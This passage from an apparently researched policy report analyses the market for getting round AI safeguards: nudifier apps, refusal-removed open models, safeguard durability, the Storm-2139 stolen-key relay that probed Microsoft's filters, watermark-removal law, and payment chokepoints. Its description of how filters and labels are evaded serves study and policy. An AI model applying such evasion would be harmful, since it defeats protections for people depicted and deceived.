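App stores have sold similar tools. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together they had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. A follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, reports 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue for the apps it identified, 31 of which had ratings that made them available to minors. The revenue figures cover whole apps, so they may include money from people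 who only wanted ordinary photo editing. Adding them to the websites' $36 million would be a mistake.

Sellers also advertise in ordinary places. Meta ran at least 11,000 advertisements for nudifiers in roughly the first eight months of 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). But advertising seems to bring in only a small part of the traffic. ISD found that 52% of visits to the ten most popular sites came from people who went straight to the site, 25% came from search engines, and under 3% came from display advertisements.

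People can also make such pictures without a service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for depicting particular people, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total. Most were on Civitai, a model-sharing site that has since come under pressure from payment firms. Of more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and the people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. A downloaded model can produce any number of pictures, so the download count is a poor measure of how many pictures exist.

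When buyers decide whether an image is worth its price, they leave out the harm to the person in the photograph, who took no part in the sale. That harm can be serious even when the image costs $1.

### Honest uses and the makers' case

A security researcher may need to ask a model much the same questions as a criminal would. Pixel Magazine lists Abliteration's main intended customers as teams that test computer defences by attacking them, malware analysts, and people who test AI agents for banks and other large organisations. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Uncensored models can also write the harmful examples that a company needs to train a filter.

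Many users of uncensored models just want a private assistant. Lin and colleagues found 229 free applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that could run on these models, including tools for processing documents and controlling a computer by voice. They judged that only 14 were designed to provide malicious services, all involving sexual role-play or storytelling.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool for removing refusals, compares AI models to search engines and says criminals use them because they are tools. He objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what a model may say. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

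Weidmann's concern about power is serious, but it is a stronger argument for letting people run and study open-weight models than for removing every refusal from them. Professionals can also get access through vetted programs. In 2026 Anthropic gave a group of trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it withheld from the public. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This arrangement meets some of the demand from security teams, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access, which is what Weidmann dislikes.

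Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made uncensored models to everyone is different. In this report's terms, a skilled evader gains little from such a model, while a casual evader may gain a great deal because he only has to download it.

Nobody knows how common harmful use is, because there is no central record of how people use these models. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack with explosives, and a member of a crime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls. Hunter worries less about the information the models provide than about the cheerful encouragement some of them give to people planning violence, especially people with nobody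 else to talk to.

### What the alteration costs in quality

Removing refusals damages a model, but usually not much. In Sokhansanj's test, 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither. Sokhansanj concludes that a criminal doesn't have to choose between a capable model and a compliant one. But the test used only unsafe requests, so it didn't measure how well the modified models do ordinary work.

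General tests suggest a small and uneven loss of ability. One widely downloaded altered version of an Alibaba model scored 83.8% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original, a difference that may be chance. On questions designed so that the popular answer is wrong, the score fell from 40.3% to 34.5%, so the altered model may have become more inclined to agree with common misconceptions.

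Such errors matter most to people who can't check the answer, such as an amateur asking about chemistry. In the buyer's calculation, q is therefore larger for the amateur than for a programmer who can test the model's code, even if both use the same model.

The choice of model probably matters more than whether its refusals have been removed. A small model that runs at home is much less capable than the best hosted models, whether or not it refuses requests. Pixel Magazine reports that Abliteration's own results for its large model also show hosted models ahead on some tests.

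### Safeguards that don't depend on refusal

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer who releases the weights could instead try to ensure that the model lacks this knowledge, or that further training can't easily change its behaviour. Unlearning does neither, because a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

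In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model to be harmful, then adjusts the weights so that the retraining achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of such retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that modest changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat the method. The original tests covered only the attacks the researchers tried, and a real attacker can try others.

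Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out text that could help with biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text (about 2,000 books). Earlier safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

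| Safeguard | How much further training it withstood | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Fewer than 100 examples can reverse it | A little further training |
| Tamper-resistant training | Hundreds of steps in its developers' tests | Modest changes to the attack |
| Data filtering | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Supplying the missing information with the question |

However well a filtered model resists retraining, it can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the request or connects the model to a search tool. But the user has to find good sources, which an amateur may struggle to do, and a model with little knowledge of the subject is less able to identify which sources are wrong.

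Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised biology without making the model much worse at writing letters or code. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, since exploiting a flaw and fixing it require overlapping knowledge. Image models are harder still to protect this way because, as ISD notes, people can adapt one to depict a particular person using only a few pictures.

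Anyone who releases a model's weights has to plan for the most persistent attacker, who can work in private for as long as he likes. If he succeeds and uploads the result, anyone can download it, which is the "break once, break everywhere" problem again. Data filtering can still help by raising F, the cost of the first success, especially if few people have both the filtered text and the skill to restore the missing knowledge.

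### How far open models trail hosted ones

A customer has no need to jailbreak a hosted model if an uncensored open-weight model can do the job, so a hosted model's safeguards protect only against misuse that uncensored models aren't capable of assisting. The difference in ability between hosted and uncensored models stopped mattering for ordinary phishing emails some time ago, but it matters much more for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

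NPR cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind. The best recent evidence suggests a shorter gap, at least in hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months before that analysis came out. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, according to SUN MEDIA, so the gap between the announcement and the open release was closer to four months.

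*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On a harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier hosted model, both scored zero on that test.

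Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits when an open competitor looks dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The two benchmarks cover only part of hacking, and they don't measure how far open models trail in biology or other subjects.

GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards before anyone altered it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Someone who could run GLM-5.3 therefore had little need for an uncensored version, although a seller could still charge for running such a large model.

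A gap of several months can still be useful. The defenders with access to Mythos Preview had months to look for flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. Restricting the hosted model gave the owners of that software time to repair it, even though it couldn't keep the model's hacking capabilities from criminals permanently.

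## What the law says about sellers and buyers

Lawmakers wrote few of the relevant laws with this trade in mind. Whether someone has broken the law usually depends on whether they breached a contract, used a workaround themselves, or sold one to others. One service can raise all three questions, and the answers may differ for the seller and the customer.

### Breaking a provider's terms

AI companies' terms forbid most of what sellers of access do. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes an agreement under which customers may not "work around any technical limitations" or rent the service out to others. Microsoft's code of conduct also forbids using its AI services to find provenance marks in order to remove them. If a jailbreak seller or relay has its own account under terms like these, it breaks its contract by serving customers.

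Breaking a contract isn't normally a crime. The AI company can close the seller's account and sue, but first it has to find out who the seller is. The seller's customers may have no contract with the company.

In the United States, the main hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans using a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a police database in return for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who signs in to his own account and types a jailbreak probably isn't hacking. But the court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits.

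| How a US seller gets access | Main legal risk | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, resold against the terms | Breach of contract | Clear |
| Own account and a jailbreak | Breach of contract, and perhaps a claim for breaking a digital lock | The second claim is contested |
| Accounts opened with false details | Breach of contract and often fraud | Mostly clear |
| Stolen API keys | Hacking and fraud | Clear |

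Many relays open accounts with false details. Microsoft sued over similar conduct in 2026, though the product wasn't an AI model. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime*, Microsoft accused two people of opening more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, then selling the certificates to criminals. Its claims included breach of contract, which it did not allege in its best-known case about AI safeguards, where the accounts belonged to other people.

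### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualized pictures of celebrities. The key gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account. The company sued in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court kept the complaint sealed until January.

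Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at different service levels and prices. Users made the pictures with these tools.

The complaint describes a system much like a relay. A user typed a request into a simple program, which sent it to the network's server. The server forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key and saved the resulting picture on a rented computer. The program also told users when Microsoft's filter rejected a request, which helped them work out what the filter would accept. Microsoft says the network made thousands of harmful images this way.

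In February 2025, Microsoft named four people it accuses of building or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified someone in Austria, whom it didn't name. To avoid complicating any criminal case, it dropped its claims against a person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

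The complaint also covers seven unnamed users. Four of them allegedly made abusive pictures of celebrities. The other three don't seem to have made anything that Microsoft's rules forbid, but Microsoft is suing them as well because they allegedly used the stolen access knowingly. (Its May 2025 account mentions ten users and says they all made forbidden images.)

Microsoft makes seven claims, the last two under Virginia law:

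| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered its computers with stolen keys and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | They got past the key check and the content filters, which control access to copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | They supplied tools made for that purpose |
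| Lanham Act, on trademarks | They spread harmful images whose metadata named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They ran a joint enterprise by means of wire fraud and fraud with stolen access codes |
| Trespass to chattels | They interfered with Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference | They used up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

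The hacking claim is the most straightforward, because a person using a stolen key has no authorization at all. The DMCA claims could matter more to the rest of the trade. Microsoft argues that its filters, as well as its keys, control access to its software. If a court agreed, a jailbreak seller with a legitimate account might also be liable. The act allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each circumvention. Microsoft counts at least 2,500 circumventions, so the damages on that claim alone could be between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

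There are good reasons to doubt the argument about filters. Someone who uses a jailbreak wants a picture or an answer and never sees the filter's code. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to apply the DMCA to a universal remote control for garage doors, because opening your own garage doesn't infringe copyright. Another appeals court later rejected that reasoning, and neither decision binds the court in Virginia. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a DMCA exemption for researchers who test AI models for harmful behaviour. It attributed the researchers' difficulties mainly to the companies' control of their platforms, which suggests that it didn't consider every jailbreak to be circumvention under the DMCA.

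The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Once the court papers became public, some members posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and Microsoft says such tips helped it name defendants. Provenance metadata also helped. The network's software could replace Microsoft's metadata with its own, but many of the pictures investigators found still had Microsoft's metadata.

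No court has yet reported a judgment on the claims. Microsoft said that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's operations up to June 2026, mentions the seizure in this case but no judgment, arrest or sentence. It does report such results for other cases; in February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court gave members of a group that sold phishing kits prison sentences of two to three years.

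If the foreign defendants never appear, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, which a court can grant without a trial. In an earlier case, Microsoft sought one against three people by submitting a *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* to a federal court in New York. A default judgment against Storm-2139 would help Microsoft keep the websites it seized, but it would do little to settle whether a jailbreak breaks a digital lock, because nobody would have argued the other side.

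### Selling humanizers and autotypers

England, Australia and Ireland have banned essay mills. Their laws target sellers, and none was written for software that rewrites a finished text.

England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence to complete all or part of a student's assignment, in commercial circumstances, if the result couldn't reasonably count as the student's own work. It also bans advertising such a service. A prosecutor could argue that a humanizer completes part of the assignment, since it chooses most of the words the student hands in. The seller could answer that the student brought an essay that a chatbot had already completed. The seller also has a defence if he didn't know, and couldn't with reasonable diligence have known, that he was doing this for a student. A company whose advertisements show students beating their university's detector would find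 that defence hard to maintain. The act doesn't cover younger children's schoolwork.

Australia's law, amended in 2020, may fit humanizers better. It bans providing students with work that forms a substantial part of an assessment they have to do themselves. A humanizer returns a text that the student submits, so the seller has less room to argue about who completed the assignment. Ireland's 2019 act covers doing an assignment for a learner in whole or in part, which leaves much the same uncertainty as in England.

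An autotyper probably falls outside all three laws if it only types. It produces false evidence about how a student wrote an essay, but it contributes nothing to the essay. A grammar checker should fall outside them too, because a student who accepts its corrections has still written the work. Paraphrasers are a less clear case. Courts don't seem to have decided any of these points.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A humanizer generates text, so its seller may have to mark the essays that customers pay to disguise. The act exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the customer's input or its meaning. A seller would argue that its tool qualifies because humanizing leaves the meaning largely intact. A regulator could reply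 that the wording is also part of the input, and that the tool replaces most of it.

Consumer law applies whether or not helping a student cheat is legal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and companies must have reasonable evidence for factual claims when they make them. The FTC has already used this power against a seller of detection tools. In 2025 it ordered Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, to stop making accuracy claims without evidence. Testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. Britain and the EU also ban misleading advertising, and since April 2025 Britain's competition regulator has been able to fine companies for it without first going to court.

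An "undetectable" claim is open to the same challenge. Undetectable AI, for example, did very well in one 2026 test and badly in another. A seller that tests its product quarterly might have evidence for a claim about a named detector on a given date, but hardly for a promise covering all detectors. Offering refunds doesn't make a false promise lawful. Services that invent a high AI score and charge to remove it are in a much weaker legal position, because the deception produces the sale.

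The FTC has been less consistent about tools that customers use to deceive other people. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, an AI writing service, for offering a feature that could produce fake customer reviews. It cancelled the order in December 2025 after concluding that the complaint didn't show a violation of the law. A humanizer seller who makes no false claims to its customers is therefore unlikely to face FTC action for now.

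### Selling a way to remove marks

American copyright law contains two bans that seem to fit a watermark remover, but an AI label may fall outside both.

The first is section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which forbids removing "copyright management information". That includes a work's title, author, owner and performers, the terms for using it, and numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. The name of the software that made the work isn't on the list, so a logo showing only that a video came from Sora probably isn't protected. A metadata record might be, if it also includes the creator's name or licence terms, because stripping the whole record removes those details too.

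The remover must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A person who removes a label to pass off a fake video as news may deceive thousands of people without infringing anyone's copyright. Many AI pictures may have no copyright to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work can't be copyrighted if its only author is a machine. The head of the Copyright Office can add to the list of protected information, perhaps including AI labels, but the removal would still have to be linked to infringement.

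The ban is much more useful to a photographer whose name someone has stripped from a genuine picture. She can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving how much money she lost.

The second ban, in section 1201, concerns digital locks and is stricter on sellers than on users. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that nobody may sell tools for getting past either access controls or copy controls. A user who gets past a lock breaks this ban only if the lock controls access, although any copying that follows may infringe copyright.

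*Section 1201* of the U.S. Code defines an access control as something that requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, "to gain access to the work". A password on a film meets this definition, but an AI label or a hidden watermark does not, because anyone can watch the video with the label or watermark still in place. Labels and watermarks also don't stop anyone from copying the file.

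Congress has considered a more direct ban. The COPIED Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have made it unlawful to tamper with provenance information in order to deceive, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

China bans tools for removing labels from AI-generated content. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. The measures don't define "maliciously", and they leave penalties to other laws.

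Someone in China with an innocent reason for wanting content without the visible label can get it lawfully under Article 9. A provider may supply it if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. OpenAI's $200 plan also seems to have offered copies without a visible label, but customers qualified by paying more.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although a later amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The marks must be as effective, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. But the act's duties fall on those who provide or use AI systems, and unlike China's rules, it does not ban removal tools. Under the first draft of the EU's voluntary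 code of practice on marking, from December 2025, companies' terms of use would forbid removing the marks, but those terms bind only a company's own customers.

California's AI Transparency Act takes a similar approach. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and amended it in October 2025, delaying its start from January to August 2026. It applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users, and doesn't cover text. They must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosures, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

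The 2025 amendment also covers some businesses that destroy marks without selling a removal service. From January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploads where they can technically avoid it. This rule could preserve more marks than a ban on removal sites would, because ordinary uploading destroys so many. The amendment also bars sites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering a generator that lacks the required disclosures.

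### One removal site under three sets of rules

Suppose a website charges $5 to remove the visible logo and the metadata from an AI-made video. The metadata names the generator but no author. A customer makes a realistic clip of a politician with a popular generator, uploads it to the site, and posts the cleaned version.

| | Selling the removal | Using the site | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
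| United States | Probably lawful under federal copyright law | Probably lawful, but may break the generator's terms | Metadata that names an author, or removal that hides an infringement |
| EU | Not banned by the AI Act | Removal not banned, but a business must disclose that the clip is a deepfake | The site using AI to fill in the picture |
| China | Banned if malicious | Banned if malicious | An innocent purpose, or a label that the measures don't require |

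In the United States, the company that runs the generator could close the customer's account, but the site may never have agreed to the company's terms. California's act doesn't cover the site, which is neither a popular generator nor a large platform that distributes other people's content. If the clip defames the politician or breaks an election law, the customer may be liable for publishing it, with or without the logo.

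The EU result depends partly on whether the site fills the gap with AI-generated pixels. If it does, the site could itself be providing an image generator and might have to mark the clip as artificial after removing the previous mark, though it would probably claim the exemption for standard editing. The AI Act's disclosure duty covers professional use, so a customer who posted the clip as a campaign consultant would have to label it, while a private citizen who posted it for his own amusement would not.

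The site and the customer would both violate China's labeling measures if they tried to deceive viewers by removing labels that the generator had added under those measures. The answer is less clear for a clip from a foreign generator that doesn't operate in China, because Article 10 protects only the labels that the measures provide for. Platforms in China must also look for signs of AI generation and warn viewers about suspicious content, so the clip might get a new label when the customer posts it.

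### Supplying uncensored models and fake-nude services

Whether someone may remove a model's refusals and publish the result depends first on the model's licence. Widely used open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow anyone to alter a model and sell it. Others forbid commercial use or list forbidden purposes. Lin and colleagues found that many websites running on uncensored models ignore bans on commercial use. The original developer could sue, but it would have to find the seller, and American courts haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

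No US federal law bans publishing a language model just because it doesn't refuse requests. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who alters a general-purpose model can take on some of its developer's duties, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The act also doesn't generally require language models to refuse dangerous questions.

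A supplier may still be liable for helping with a particular crime. In England, the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or other article believing it is likely to be used for hacking. A seller who advertises a chatbot on a crime forum as a tool for breaking into companies risks that charge. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model with its refusals removed, for anyone to download, is much harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to prove that the publisher believed it was likely to be used for hacking.

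People injured by a model may also try to sue its supplier. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They would cover a company that charges for access to an uncensored model, but probably not a hobbyist who uploads one for free. An injured person would still have to show that the product was defective, and the seller would argue that it wasn't, because it answered every question as promised.

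Lawmakers have been much stricter about fake nudes. The EU's amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. It took effect in December 2026. Under the deal negotiated in May, the ban covers systems offered for that purpose and also those offered without reasonable safety measures against it. An image service that does nothing to stop such requests is therefore covered even if it calls itself a general photo editor. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. €35 million is about the estimated combined annual income of all 85 sites in Mantzarlis and Lakatos's review.

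In the United States, these sites mostly fall under older or narrower laws. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, partly under California's law against unfair business practices. In 2025, California made it easier to sue anyone who knowingly helps run sites for non-consensual fake pornography, including companies that keep supplying services to such sites after a warning.

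### What buyers risk

A student who uses a humanizer rarely risks prosecution. The English, Australian and Irish laws leave discipline to universities, which can fail or expel students for misconduct. In the buyer's calculation, L is therefore mostly an academic penalty that depends on the university's rules.

When a customer of a fake-nude service commits a crime depends on the country. In England, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since February 2026, so a customer can commit a crime without sharing the picture. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, but doesn't punish someone who makes one of an adult and keeps it private. State laws may go further. Sexual images of children are criminal in both countries under separate, much harsher laws. The EU's ban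 on using these systems applies to professional users, so private customers fall under each member country's criminal law instead.

A relay customer's legal risk depends largely on what he knows. If he doesn't know that the relay uses stolen keys, he lacks the intent that American hacking and fraud offences generally require. Microsoft says that the three Storm-2139 users who made nothing forbidden knew the keys were stolen. A price 90% below the official one could make a customer's claim that he didn't know harder to believe, especially if he is a programmer who knows what the tokens normally cost. It doesn't prove that he knew, since not all cheap access is stolen.

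## Cutting sellers off from payments, search and hosting

Suing a seller abroad can take years, and the seller may never appear in court. A payment processor can close the seller's account in a day if it decides the business breaks its rules. Companies that many sellers depend on, such as payment processors, search engines and web hosts, are called chokepoints.

Selling a jailbreak to the public exposes the seller in a way that using it privately doesn't. Someone who uses it alone needs only an account with the AI company. To sell it to a thousand customers, he has to advertise, take payments, and keep a website or channel running. Investigators can find him as customers do, buy from him, and see which companies he relies on.

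Sellers depend on some of those companies much more than others. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studied the spam trade, looked for the resources that most affected profit and cost the most to switch. Losing such a resource mainly lowers n, the number of customers, in the seller's sum.

### The banks behind spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues carried out the best-known search for a chokepoint in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They gathered almost a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and identified the sales programme behind each one. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then made more than 100 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, to see which bank received the money.

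Bank details for 76 purchases led to only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month, on demand |
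| Bank account | Three banks covered over 95% of the goods | Setup fees, and days or weeks of checks |

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared. They proposed that American card issuers refuse to settle certain kinds of payment with the banks that served spammers. Test purchases could reveal a new bank quickly, whereas a seller needed at least five days to open an account, even through a middleman.

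The study showed where spammers were vulnerable, but it didn't test what would happen if the banks cut them off. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. By Savage's figures, direct costs took about 71% of a spam programme's revenue and indirect costs 13%, leaving a profit of 16%. If direct costs fell in step with sales and indirect costs stayed the same, sales would have to fall by more than half before the programme lost money.

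Sellers can also now accept cryptocurrency, which was barely an option in 2010. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) still describes ways of collecting money as scarce compared with accounts and web traffic, which are cheap and easy to replace. But a seller whose customers are willing to pay in cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank's approval.

### Police action against denial-of-service sellers

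A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Businesses known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill. They have similar prices and customers to the sellers of AI workarounds, and researchers have measured what happened when PayPal and the police acted against booters.

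PayPal acted first. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes how researchers posed as buyers at nearly two dozen booters to find the PayPal accounts that received the money. PayPal then froze the accounts and the money in them. One large booter, vDOS, had been taking in more than $42,000 a month through PayPal and bitcoin. According to PYMNTS, PayPal's action halved vDOS's profits and cut the number of attacks it launched by 40% or more. Some of its customers may have gone to a competitor, and booters in general switched to cryptocurrency.

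Police seizures of website addresses had a shorter effect. The FBI seized 15 in December 2018, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one booter was back among the world's million most visited sites within three days, using an address it had registered that June and kept in reserve.

A larger operation followed in two waves. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured its effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack records and traffic to the seized addresses, which the police redirected to a page the researchers ran.

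| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters hit | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear change |

The first wave of seizures took about half of the working booters offline. Those that returned had 80–90% fewer visits, even though their new addresses closely resembled the old ones. But the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new ones opened. The seizures therefore did lasting damage to many sellers but very little to the trade as a whole. The six-week dip in attacks may even overstate the seizures' effect, since attacks often fall around Christmas.

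A much cheaper measure targeted customers instead. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for booter services that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), as recounted by Vu and colleagues, found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many booter customers wrongly believed the attacks were legal, so a warning could change some minds. It would be less useful against someone who knows the law and has already decided to break it.

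### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai, the model-sharing site, is the clearest AI case of pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had banned several kinds of sexual content and images of self-harm. It also stopped users from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. Even so, from 23 May 2025, users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for the credits they spend on generating pictures, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

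Civitai then banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws and the payment firms (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of real celebrities, also under pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

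The models were easy to move. Users had downloaded many of them before the ban in an organised effort to preserve them, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*), about a seventh of the number researchers had counted earlier. The payment firms clearly changed what a large site would host, but nobody knows how much abuse this prevented, because there are no published figures for Civitai's traffic before and after the ban or for how many fake pictures people made.

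Some people who give models away also depend on payment firms. *Monet* (2026) examined 5,405 image models tailored for harmful uses and found 1,393 links to outside services in the models' descriptions. Some led to PayPal or Alipay for donations, and others to sites that sell subscriptions. Closing those accounts would reduce the makers' income and perhaps their interest in making more models, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

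### Advertisements, apps and hosts for fake-nude services

Websites that sell fake nudes rely on few companies. ISD found that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages, served 104 of the 181 sites on its list. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit by the publication Indicator that found Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 sites, and 53 let users sign in with Google. Many sites also seem to share an owner. If Cloudflare dropped these customers, more than half the sites on ISD's list would need a new provider, though ISD warns that they could find one quickly unless other providers acted too.

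Payment companies have less power to cut off sellers than they appear to. ISD found signs of the card processor Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but a logo doesn't prove that a site has a working account. In a closer examination of 28 sites, ISD found "pay by card" buttons that led to cryptocurrency middlemen. This arrangement gives customers a familiar checkout page but makes it hard for the card company to tell what the money is for. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google therefore handle some of the money, although both forbid apps that make such images.

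Removing advertisements has had little visible effect so far. In June 2025 Meta promised a crackdown and sued a company that ran a network of nudifier sites and had repeatedly got around its advertising checks. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025. At least 11,000 more ran in roughly the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate may have fallen by about a third, but both figures are minimum counts that depend on how thoroughly someone searched.

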